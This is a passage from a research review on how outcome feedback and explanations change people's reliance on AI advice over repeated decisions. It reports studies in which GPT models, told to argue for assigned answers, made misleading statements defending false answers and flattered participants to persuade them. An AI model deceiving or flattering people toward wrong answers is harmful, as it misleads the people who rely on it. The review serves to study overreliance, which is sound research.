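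The effect of feedback on explanation-driven overreliance therefore depends on what the outcomes show about the AI. Averaged over both records, conversation led to more switching than hints did, by 28.5 points with feedback and 25.5 points without it. Feedback changed this difference in opposite directions for good and bad advisers, so researchers who reported only the average could conclude that feedback had no influence on how persuasive the arguments were.

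### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited these advisers online and gave them the same task as the model, arguing for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice saw outcomes, and the advisers had either a helpful or a mixed record. On the final question, 90% of participants switched to the model's answer when its record was helpful, and 55% switched when its record was mixed. With human advisers, 51% switched when the record was helpful and 45% when it was mixed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

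No group received bare hints, and every group received feedback, so the experiment can't show how seeing outcomes changes the effect of explanations. It does suggest that a good record helps an adviser less if the adviser explains badly. When human advisers argued for true answers, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% for the language model. One adviser correctly argued that a helium balloon moves forward in an accelerating car, but said that helium makes the balloon "defy gravity". A listener who later learned that the answer was right might still not trust that adviser's next argument.

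The language model also wrote messages about four times as long as the human ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides evidence that the amount of text affects persuasion. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. After training with a coaching tool, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

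### Whether true claims persuade better

If false answers are harder to defend, talking with the model might help people catch its errors even when they never see outcomes, because they could use its arguments to tell right answers from wrong ones. The four experiments give mixed evidence for this.

On the final question of Experiment 1, the adviser persuaded 76% of people when its answer was true and 82% when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance. True answers had no advantage on the final question of Experiment 2 either. In the first conversations of those two experiments, however, the adviser persuaded 84% of people when its answer was true and 57% when it was false. On the final question of Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded 65% of people with true answers and 33% with false ones. The language model persuaded 78% and 63%, a smaller difference that was not quite statistically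 significant.

Participants' confidence explains some of the disagreement. Jones and colleagues pooled the 677 first and final conversations in which a language model disagreed with the participant, excluding those where the model's record determined whether its answer was true. True answers persuaded participants 81% of the time, and false ones 71%. They estimated that true answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Almost all of the advantage came from people whose first answer was right and who kept it when they were sure of it. People felt unsure about the final questions in Experiments 1 and 2, so they had little basis for noticing a bad argument.

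But confidence alone doesn't produce the advantage. During the introductory trials of Experiment 3, among people without feedback, arguments for true answers persuaded 81% and arguments for false ones 48%. With bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Compared with a hint, the conversation raised acceptance of right advice by 56 points and of wrong advice by 16. The arguments therefore helped people tell right advice from wrong, but they also increased overreliance.

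Some of this help came from the model abandoning its position. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in 1 of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. Nearly half of the concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The model sometimes had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the correct answer was day 9. When Jones and colleagues dropped conversations with concessions from the pooled data, the overall advantage of true answers fell just short of significance. GPT-5 never conceded in its 702 conversations, although Experiment 4 had also dropped the questions that caused the most trouble. People may get less of this accidental help from models that follow instructions more strictly.

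There is little sign that feedback helped people tell true arguments from false ones. Only Experiment 1 of the four combined feedback, an unhelpful record and a final answer that could be true or false. The extra confidence that people gained from true arguments over false ones was 28 points smaller after an unhelpful record than after a helpful one, and 37 points smaller than after a mixed one. People who had watched the adviser fail four times apparently discounted its true arguments along with its false ones. This is weak evidence, because the corresponding differences in how many people switched were not significant and only 37 people had the unhelpful adviser, but it fits a general loss of trust better than growing skill at judging arguments.

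*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found more selective resistance. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with pay for correct answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Agreement with its wrong arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question, while agreement with its right ones did not decline significantly. By these estimates, the gap between the two grew by about 10 points over the quiz. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants learned to discount the model after noticing that it was unreliable, but they did not compare people who saw outcomes with people who didn't. At 1.6 points per question, agreement would fall by only about 6 points over five conversations, far too little for Jones and colleagues to have detected in their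 groups without feedback.

### What a conversation adds besides reasons

The difference between the conversation and the bare hint only roughly measures the effect of an explanation, because the two groups differed in much more than whether they got reasons. The model had instructions to build rapport and a memory of earlier conversations with the same person. It complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning in about a third of all conversations. When it did so in its first message to someone who disagreed with it, the odds of persuading that person were about 2.5 times as high. Jones and colleagues did not randomize the flattery, so it may not have caused the difference, but a written explanation without compliments could well be less persuasive than these conversations.

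The hint and the conversation also differed in length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The number of messages made little difference to persuasion in the four experiments, but even a short conversation contains far more text than a one-line hint. The hint was also labeled as coming from an "LLM Assistant", while the conversation partner was called only "an advisor", which could matter if some students were wary of anything labeled as AI. A third group that read a single fixed argument under the same label as the hint would have separated the effect of giving reasons from many of the other differences.

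The track records were also unlike those of most real systems. Anyone who notices that an adviser is always wrong on two-option questions can choose the other option, so such an adviser should be unusually easy to learn from. An AI that is right 80% of the time would usually make one error or none in four trials, and users would learn much less about it. The mixed adviser, which was right half of the time, is the closest to such a system, but Experiment 3 left it out. That experiment therefore provides no estimate of how feedback changes the influence of arguments from an AI that is usually right and sometimes wrong.

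Five short conversations in a single session also cannot show what happens over weeks of use. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and stronger incentives might have made them check the arguments more carefully. The first three samples were undergraduates at one American university. The online adults in Experiment 4 responded to the language model's record, but all of them saw outcomes. The finding that people learn nothing useful about the adviser without feedback therefore comes only from students.

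According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers lost access to GPT-4.5 in July 2025, so nobody can rerun the first three experiments with the same adviser. The same page lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-5 in Experiment 4. Newer models may argue better for wrong answers as well as right ones. GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

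## How reliance on explained advice changes from trial to trial

Jones and colleagues compared people who saw outcomes with people who didn't, but their advisers had only four conversations in which to build a record. Other researchers have followed people through 14 to 30 decisions in a row, usually with an AI that occasionally fails. These studies can show when reliance drops and whether it recovers, but none of them compares people who see outcomes with people who don't.

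### One failure after a perfect start

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) had 449 online workers run a virtual lemonade stand for 14 days, with real money at stake. Each morning, players saw a weather forecast, which was right 80% of the time, and chose how many cups to make. From day 3, an adviser recommended a number after players had chosen, and they could switch to it or keep their own. At the end of each day, they saw the actual weather, the demand and their sales, so they could tell how good the advice had been.

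Every group got the same advice, but the wording around it differed. One group saw only the algorithm's number. A second also read that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands. For a third, a feature-based explanation added that the algorithm used the player's previous sales and market demand. For a fourth, a performance-based explanation instead added "with 90 percent certainty". A fifth group got unexplained advice from a supposed human expert.

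For four days, the recommendation matched demand exactly. Across all groups, the share of players who took the advice rose from 60% on day 3 to 85.5% on day 7. On day 7, the forecast was sunny and the adviser recommended the maximum of ten cups, but demand was zero. The share who took the advice fell to 61% on day 8.

| Explanation | Fall in adoption after the failure | Adoption on day 8 |
|---|---|---|
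| None | 41% | 54% |
| Performance-based | 21% | about 68% |
| Feature-based | 16% | about 68% |

The falls in adoption appear to be relative to the starting rate, because the reported average of 28% fits a drop from 85.5% to 61%. So without an explanation, adoption must have fallen from roughly 92% to 54%. The approximate day 8 figures follow from the published regression.

This is the cushioning pattern described earlier, but the evidence for it is weak. Both comparisons with unexplained advice were barely significant (p = .045 and p = .050), and Ben David and colleagues made many comparisons. The difference may also have been short-lived. By day 10, 65% of the players without an explanation were taking the advice again, and the performance-based group was no longer clearly more likely to take it.

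Players who kept following the adviser after day 7 were probably right. A careful learner with the Beta(8,2) belief from the earlier examples would have put its accuracy at 86% after the four good days and 80% after the failure, so one bad day should have changed little. The failure also gave players no reason to prefer their own judgment, because demand on sunny days was normally eight to ten cups, and anyone who relied on the forecast would have lost almost as much as those who followed the adviser. The adviser's later recommendations were accurate again, and players who had abandoned it missed out on them. In this game, cushioning mostly protected people from relying on the AI too little.

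This cushioning might have done harm if the adviser had kept failing, because its advice would still have come with the same explanations. The game can't test this because it scripted only one failure, on day 7. Players decided whether to take that day's advice before they saw the result, and they took it no more often with an explanation than without one, so there is no sign that explanations caused overreliance that day. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the adviser did keep failing, feedback seemed to narrow the percentage-point gap in reliance between advice with an argument and advice without one, whereas cushioning would have widened it.

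*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* also found no difference between ways of helping trust recover after an error. In it, 68 people rated a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which was wrong. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. The recovery was similar whether people got confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or user feedback. With only about 23 people per strategy, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Everyone got one of the strategies, so the experiment can't show whether all three helped compared with doing nothing.

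### Human-like explanations from good and bad advisers

The lemonade adviser was excellent on all but one day, whereas *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) varied the AI's overall accuracy. Participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI that had either high or low accuracy and gave either human-like or more abstract explanations. *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) added a replication with comparable results.

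People trusted and followed the accurate AI more than the inaccurate one. Reliance did not decline over the 20 cases, and reported trust in the accurate AI rose. Human-like explanations increased trust and reliance only when the AI was accurate, which suggests that they did not simply make any advice more persuasive. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that a good record made an adviser's arguments more convincing.

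Higher average reliance is not evidence that people used the explanations to avoid errors, because it could include more acceptance of wrong estimates. Every participant also got an explanation, so the experiment compares two styles of explanation and can't measure the effect of giving an explanation versus none.

Neither abstract states whether participants learned the actual sentence after each case. They could have used this feedback to learn which AI to trust, but without it they must have judged the AI by its advice, for example by noticing an implausibly long sentence for a minor theft. The lack of a decline is compatible with both possibilities. People may have discounted the inaccurate AI from the first case, or adjusted to it so early that the rest of the sequence looks flat.

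Kahr and colleagues also found that trust and reliance in earlier cases predicted trust and reliance in later ones. This could mean that experience with the AI carries over from case to case, or that some people are more trusting than others throughout.

### Early and late errors

The effect of an error on reliance can depend on when it occurs. In another experiment on legal cases, reported in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people evaluate 14 cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. They placed an error either early or late in the sequence. Reported trust fell after both early and late errors, but reliance fell significantly only after early ones. Trust and reliance both later recovered.

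A careful learner would also react more strongly to an early error than to a late one. Suppose the learner again starts with the Beta(8,2) belief and the AI is wrong once in 14 cases. An error on the third case lowers the learner's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 83% to 77%. An error on the twelfth lowers it only from 90% to 86%, because the learner has already seen eleven right answers. Greater tolerance of late errors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have become complacent.

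After all 14 cases, however, this learner would estimate the AI's accuracy at 87.5% in both orders, so early errors should change reliance along the way but not its final level. Real users may be less consistent. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), concludes that some initial experiences anchor people's behavior and lead to temporary overreliance or underreliance. It also reports that people tolerated errors more as they grew familiar with an AI, which may not always be appropriate. Pareek (2024) points out that reliance can recover in response to better advice only if users can detect the improvement.

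A student conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance reports a different result for trust. People considered the AI more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, but the weight they gave its advice did not differ. If they filled in the questionnaire at the end of the session, this may be because trust had more time to recover after an early error. Measuring trust after every case and measuring it once at the end can therefore give opposite answers about which error reduced trust more.

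Differences in when the advice fails also make studies harder to compare. The lemonade adviser gave good advice for four days before it failed, while the trivia model made its mistake on the third question. Any difference in how quickly people recovered in the two experiments may be partly due to this timing.

### Explanations over thirty rounds

A longer sequence of trials can show how the effect of explanations changes over time. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had online participants manage a bread store and decide how many loaves to order each day. Participants played five rounds alone, then 30 with an AI. In each round with the AI, they chose a quantity, saw the AI's recommendation, and then either kept their own number or adopted the AI's.

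A "black-box" group got only general information about the AI. Other groups learned why the AI was designed as it was, how it calculated its recommendations step by step, or both. Another group could see the AI's cumulative profit next to their own. The table shows how often each group followed the AI and how much this differed from the black-box group at the start and end of the 30 rounds. The differences are approximations calculated from the published regression.

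| Information about the AI | Followed the AI overall | Gap to black box, first round | Gap to black box, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only (black box) | 45% | | |
| Why it was designed this way | 47% | −5 points | +7 points |
| How it calculates | 40% | −11 points | −2 points |
| Why and how | 36% | −15 points | −4 points |
| Its running profit | 48% | −4 points | +11 points |

Explaining the calculation made people follow the AI less. Altintas and colleagues suggest, based on participants' comments, that people who understood the method came to believe they could do better themselves. They were usually mistaken, since only 8.5% of all participants earned more than the AI.

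This negative effect largely faded, as people who got both explanations began about 15 points below the black-box group and ended about 4 points below it. But erosion, in which the track record gradually replaces a first impression, doesn't fit the design explanation, whose effect went from slightly negative to positive instead of shrinking toward zero. Compared with the black-box group, nearly every group with extra information became more willing to follow the AI over the rounds, which looks more like slow cushioning. The size of this shift is very uncertain, and the estimates are compatible with anything from almost no change to more than 20 points.

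Forgetting could also explain part of why the explanations' influence faded. Participants got the explanations when the researchers introduced the AI, so by the thirtieth round, an explanation of its calculations might have had less influence even on someone who had ignored every outcome. Separately, the comparison with the profit-display group is weaker because Altintas and colleagues recruited that group four months after the others.

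The bread store also shows how outcomes can mislead. In one version, daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves, and in the other between 50 and 950. Someone who ordered 500 loaves every day would miss demand by 25 loaves on average in the first version and by 225 in the second. So when demand was volatile, even excellent advice looked wrong on most days. Reliance on the black-box AI fell by about one percentage point per round in the volatile version and stayed nearly level in the other. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people judged the AI by how well it matched each day's demand, although its purpose was to maximize long-run profit.

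People in the volatile version would have earned 27% more by always following the AI, so this fall in reliance reduced their earnings. The experiment provides little evidence about overreliance, because no single recommendation was clearly right or wrong and Altintas and colleagues did not analyze the bad ones separately.

### Explanations only when trust is low

If reliance rises and falls with experience, the same explanation may help on some trials and harm on others. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing fictional patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered on their own, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

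These ratings were closely related to what people did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. A run of good outcomes may therefore make a user more likely to accept the AI's next error, although some of the relationship could reflect lasting differences between trusting and skeptical people.

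Srinivasan and Thomason then compared users who never got explanations, users who always did, and users who got them only when their last trust rating was below 5. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each explanation, in three or four sentences, to support whatever answer the AI had given, so the explanations were misleading whenever the AI was wrong.

Explaining only when trust was low worked best. Compared with no explanation at those moments, it cut rejection of the AI's correct answers by 13 to 31%, depending on the task, and improved final accuracy by 10 to 19%. The combined rate of rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones also fell, so any increase in accepting wrong answers did not cancel out the benefit. Constant explanations made the doctors less accurate than no explanations did.

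One possible reason, which Srinivasan and Thomason suspect, is that people who always saw explanations saw many misleading ones and so lost faith in explanations generally. If so, users learn from outcomes to discount explanations. But the comparison pools all 30 problems, so it can't show whether the explanations lost influence as the errors accumulated.

It is also hard to compare all three groups at moments of low trust. The adaptive group and the group without explanations follow the same procedure until a person's trust rating first drops below 5, so those two groups can be compared fairly at that moment. People in the third group have seen explanations from the start, and those who still distrust the AI may be unusually skeptical or may just have seen a bad explanation.

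Part of the benefit could come from slowing people down. Whenever an explanation appeared, participants had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In a later experiment, a forced 10-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. Giving people reasons why the AI might be wrong when trust was high also reduced overreliance, by 10 to 23%. Explaining why a recommendation might be wrong could therefore offset some of the trust that a good track record creates.

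### When trust falls before the user sees an error

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) illustrates how easily a trust curve can mislead. In the study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians judged an AI's recommendations for 21 short patient cases. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated it on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and willingness to act on it, and then learned whether it was correct. They won ten points for accepting a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, and lost ten otherwise.

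The AI's first four recommendations were right and the next two were wrong. In one series of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth case to 3.56 on the fifth. Participants gave each rating before they got feedback on that case, so the drop was not a reaction to learning that the AI had failed. Something about the fifth case or its recommendation must have made them suspicious.

Over the whole session, participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and 84% of the right ones. They could tell right from wrong recommendations to some degree, but overreliance remained common. The AI's track record alone would not have prevented this, even though the AI was right in only 10 of 21 cases. A learner who began with a Beta(8,2) belief about its accuracy, which has a mean of 80%, would still have estimated it at 58% at the end. With equal points at stake for accepting and rejecting,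 that learner would have kept accepting every recommendation that did not look wrong.

Choudhury and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to each of two series of cases. In series A, average trust fell from 5.04 on the first case to 3.21 on the last. In series B, it began at 4.80 and ended at 4.32, and the researchers found no overall decline across the cases. Both groups got feedback and saw an AI that was wrong 11 times, so feedback on a poor AI does not by itself lead to a steady fall in trust.

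The researchers can't say why the series differed. The series contained different patients, and the errors came at different points after the eighth case. Participants in series B had only 45 seconds per case. By chance, 25 of the 34 people in series B had more than ten years of experience, compared with 13 of 34 in series A. The difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations did not clearly grow over the session. All participants saw the recommendations in the same format, so the study measures overreliance but not how much an explanation adds to it.

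### Other causes of the same curve

Reliance may change steadily over a session for reasons other than seeing outcomes. With practice, people may get better at the task and need less help. As they tire, they may accept advice to save effort, or stop reading it. If later cases are harder, they may rely on the AI more, or they may trust it less, as Choudhury and colleagues found for cases that participants considered difficult.

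Suppose acceptance of explained advice falls from 80% to 65% over 20 cases when participants see outcomes. If it falls from 80% to 68% in a similar group that never sees outcomes, seeing them accounts for only three of the 15 percentage points. Without the second group, a researcher could attribute the whole drop to learning from outcomes.

An abrupt change at a known moment is easier to interpret because fatigue and practice build up gradually. They can't plausibly explain why people adopted far fewer of the lemonade adviser's recommendations the day after it failed. The drop that Ahn and colleagues found after harmful advice also followed particular outcomes. Neither finding shows that people go on to learn the right level of reliance over a longer period.

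Randomly assigning who sees explanations also helps, because practice and fatigue cancel out of the difference between the groups if they affect both equally. But they may not. A tired participant might stop reading explanations, and the explanation effect would then shrink over the session just as it would if outcomes had taught people to ignore explanations.

Without feedback, persuasion showed no systematic change across the four introductory conversations that Jones and colleagues used, so practice and fatigue probably mattered little there. That result is weaker evidence about sessions of 20 or 30 decisions. Giving participants the cases in different orders would control for differences in difficulty. To separate learning from practice and fatigue, researchers would also have to hide the outcomes from some participants who see explanations and some who don't.

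## Whether users learn to tell helpful from misleading explanations

Users who grow warier after an AI's errors may still be no better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones. Two recent experiments indicate how well people do this without training.

### Judging answers that users can't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the problems were too hard for them to solve, so they had to judge the AI's answer largely by what came with it. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

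In the study by Palod and colleagues, one group saw only the model's answer. The other groups also saw an argument for the answer, the model's reasoning trace (the long text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, or arguments both for and against the answer. They describe no step in which participants learned the correct answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
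|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

People in every group with an explanation separated right answers from wrong ones better than people in the group without one, and the reasoning traces helped as much as the two-sided arguments, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments genuinely helped. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. The traces helped by making people accept more right answers. The two-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by as much, which makes them the better choice where accepting an error would do serious harm.

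These differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Even if every judgment were independent, the margin of error on the difference in discrimination between two groups would be about 19 points, so chance could account for the gap between 6 and 21. Still, some benefit without feedback would fit Jones and colleagues' finding that true arguments often persuaded people more than false ones.

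After each judgment, participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. In the reasoning-trace group, they had accepted 87% of the answers whose trace they called helpful and 36% of the rest. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong in 45% of the cases with a helpful trace and 56% of the cases with an unhelpful one. An unhelpful trace was at most a weak sign of error, but participants' decisions closely matched their ratings. For the one-sided arguments, the error rates were 49% and 53%, so an unhelpful rating was hardly a sign of error. Participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some of the close match may arise because they called a trace unhelpful when they had already rejected the answer.

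Feedback could in principle teach these users to react less to how helpful a trace seems, but an 11-point difference in error rates is hard to notice from outcomes. Even a statistician who recorded every case would need more than 600 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### A cue that carried no information

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people responded to a cue that did not indicate whether the AI was right. In the experiment, 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations.

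People who saw only the overall verdict followed it 68% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. People who also saw the separate verdicts and the explanations followed it 77% and 65% of the time. The gap between following right and wrong verdicts was about 12 points in the first group and 13 in the second. The extra information raised accuracy from 62% to 67%, but only because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Following it on every car would have given them 75% accuracy.

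When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. People treated agreement as evidence that the AI was right, even though the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed.

Participants got no outcome feedback, so they could not discover this. Even feedback on 16 cars would probably not have been enough. Each person saw eight cars on which the verdicts agreed, and the AI was wrong on about two of them. Someone who believed the AI was 90% reliable when the verdicts agreed would expect two or more errors in eight cases about a fifth of the time, so two errors would give them little reason to change their mind.

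### Training with explanations of different quality

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave people feedback and varied how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 online participants a series of jagged curves, each with a region highlighted as the explanation, and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label the curve A or B. The AI looked at one short stretch of the curve and chose A if that stretch contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size ran along the rest of the curve, so participants needed the highlighting to know where to look.

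For one group, the highlighting marked the stretch that the AI used. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that it overlapped with that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%, and the overlap was the same in every explanation a participant saw. Participants first made 20 predictions and learned after each one which label the AI had chosen, then made 20 more without feedback.

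| Overlap with the stretch the AI used | Correct predictions in the test | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

During training, only the group given fully correct explanations scored reliably above chance (50%), doing so by the seventh trial. However, Baer and colleagues calculated accuracy cumulatively, so early guesses lowered each group's later figures. In the test, the 85% group also scored clearly above chance, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It is uncertain whether this group did worse than the fully correct group.

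The averages also don't show that some people learned the task and others didn't. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Shifting the highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI well.

Feedback did not make all participants realize that their explanations were of little use. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct explanations. Participants in the first two groups had just had 20 opportunities to notice that their predictions were little better than chance. Many may have blamed themselves or the difficulty of the task because they had no better explanations for comparison. This lack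 of comparison also means that the experiment tests whether people can learn from imperfect explanations, not whether they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

### Predicting an AI and catching its mistakes

The participants in that experiment also had no advice to accept or reject. They predicted the AI's answers, which were always right. Their scores therefore don't show whether they would have caught wrong advice or accepted it.

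Suppose a model labels a hotel review as fake whenever it names the city. An explanation that highlights the city's name would be correct about the model, and users would soon predict its labels perfectly. They would catch its errors only if they also realized that naming the city is a bad reason to call a review fake. Baer and colleagues also distinguish between an explanation that is right about the model and one that is right about the task, and suggest varying the two separately in future experiments.

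Learning how an AI decides can still help people catch some errors. A person who has learned that a peak means A could notice if the AI labeled a curve A when the highlighted stretch contained a valley. But this works only if the person looks at the curve as well as the explanation. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighting.

A transparent model may similarly draw attention away from the case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which people who could see how a model reached its prediction could be less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning. For example, a price estimate might follow from a house's floor area and number of rooms but be far too high because the house has no roof. Someone checking the arithmetic could overlook the missing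 roof. If the screen then shows the true price, they learn that the model was wrong but may not connect the error with the roof, and so may miss the next error of the same kind.

Misleading explanations can also leave users less able to judge for themselves. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues (2024) in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. Non-experts were affected most, probably because experts could compare the explanation with the bird. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, incorrect written explanations of architectural styles lowered people's accuracy both while they worked with the AI and when they later did the task alone. These experiments did not isolate the effect of feedback, but they suggest that users may learn false rules from misleading explanations, which would make the AI's next error harder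 to recognize.

### Practice in finding errors

In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), teaching people directly to find an AI's errors did not help. The study's 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's label and its highlighted words. The AI was right on eight of every ten reviews. Participants judged ten reviews, did a practice session and then judged ten more.

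In the practice session, three groups "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the AI's label was right, then learned whether it was and which highlights they should have changed. A control group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

After the practice, when people in the debugging groups had first answered wrongly, they switched to the AI's right answer less often than before (30% of the time, down from 38%). When they had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer about as often as before (39%, compared with 36%). Their overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, a statistically significant drop, but the change in accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, which included the control group. The practice may therefore not have caused the decline, and there is no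 sign that it helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

The choice of practice reviews may have contributed to the lower reliance. The AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews, compared with two of every ten reviews in the main task. A careful learner who began with the Beta(8,2) belief and did not know that the practice set was unusual would have lowered their estimate of the AI's accuracy from 80% to 67%. The group that saw the AI's errors first had the largest drop in switching to its advice, from 39% to 29%. Yet the debugging groups' average estimate of the AI's accuracy was about 60% both before and after the practice, so they were underrating it from the start.

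He and colleagues also balanced the practice set so that informative highlights came with right and wrong labels equally often, so participants couldn't learn to spot errors from whether the highlights looked informative. They had to work out the right answer themselves, using the highlighted words and written guidelines on fake reviews. With only two examples of each combination, they had little opportunity to learn how.

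### A judgment that feedback can improve

People can improve within a similarly short session if the material contains signs they can find. In Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of short passages that continued the same text, one written by a human and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and had to identify the human one. The researchers randomly assigned them to learn the answer after every pair or to see only their overall results at the end.

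People with feedback got 65.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people without it. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair for people with feedback, but didn't detectably improve for the others. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a mistaken strategy, but nobody with feedback was.

Part of the improvement seems to have come from participants relying less on readability, a misleading cue. Without feedback, their odds of being correct were about eight times as high when they found the human passage easier to read than when they found the AI's passage easier. This suggests that they often assumed the more readable passage was the human one. With feedback, the odds were only about three times as high. Feedback also made participants' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Both groups were about equally confident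 on average, but participants without feedback were right less than half of the time when they felt most certain, a problem the feedback group did not have.

People who receive explained advice face a similar task if the AI argues fluently for wrong answers, since they too must stop treating good writing as a sign of quality. But Milička and colleagues gave their participants no advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would resist an argument for a wrong answer.

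The task was also unusually well suited to learning. Every pair showed a human passage beside an AI passage, so each outcome provided a new example of both. By contrast, users of a mostly accurate AI see far fewer wrong recommendations, and they never see one next to a right recommendation for the same case.

### How often the AI has to be wrong

When errors are rare, users have fewer chances to learn what they look like, and signs of error also become less reliable. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an AI's explanations look poor half the time when its advice is wrong and a tenth of the time when its advice is right. The more accurate the AI is, the less likely it is that advice with a poor explanation is wrong.

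| AI's accuracy | Poor explanations per 100 cases | Share of these where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 83% |
| 80% | 18 | 56% |
| 95% | 12 | 21% |

A user who is right 65% of the time alone should reject poorly explained answers from the first two AIs but accept them from the third, because 79% of the third AI's poorly explained answers are right. Once an AI's accuracy exceeds about 90%, recognizing a poor explanation would not help this user choose between the AI's answer and their own, although it could still prompt them to check the answer another way.

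The table also shows a drawback of practice sets with many errors, like the one He and colleagues used. Such a set lets people see the sign more often, but it can teach them that a poor explanation nearly always means a wrong answer. Suppose they then worked with the AI that is right 95% of the time and rejected all 12 poorly explained answers in every 100. On average, 9.5 of those 12 answers would be right, but people using their own judgment would get only 7.8 right, so they would do worse than if they had never learned the sign. Anyone who trains users this way should therefore also tell them how often the AI is likely to be wrong in actual use.

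## Repeated use when outcomes are hidden, late or partial

Outside the laboratory, people may use an AI for months without learning which of its answers were right. They still judge it, mainly by comparing its answers with what they already believe. This can work, but it can also make an AI that gives bad advice seem reliable.

### Agreement as a stand-in for the correct answer

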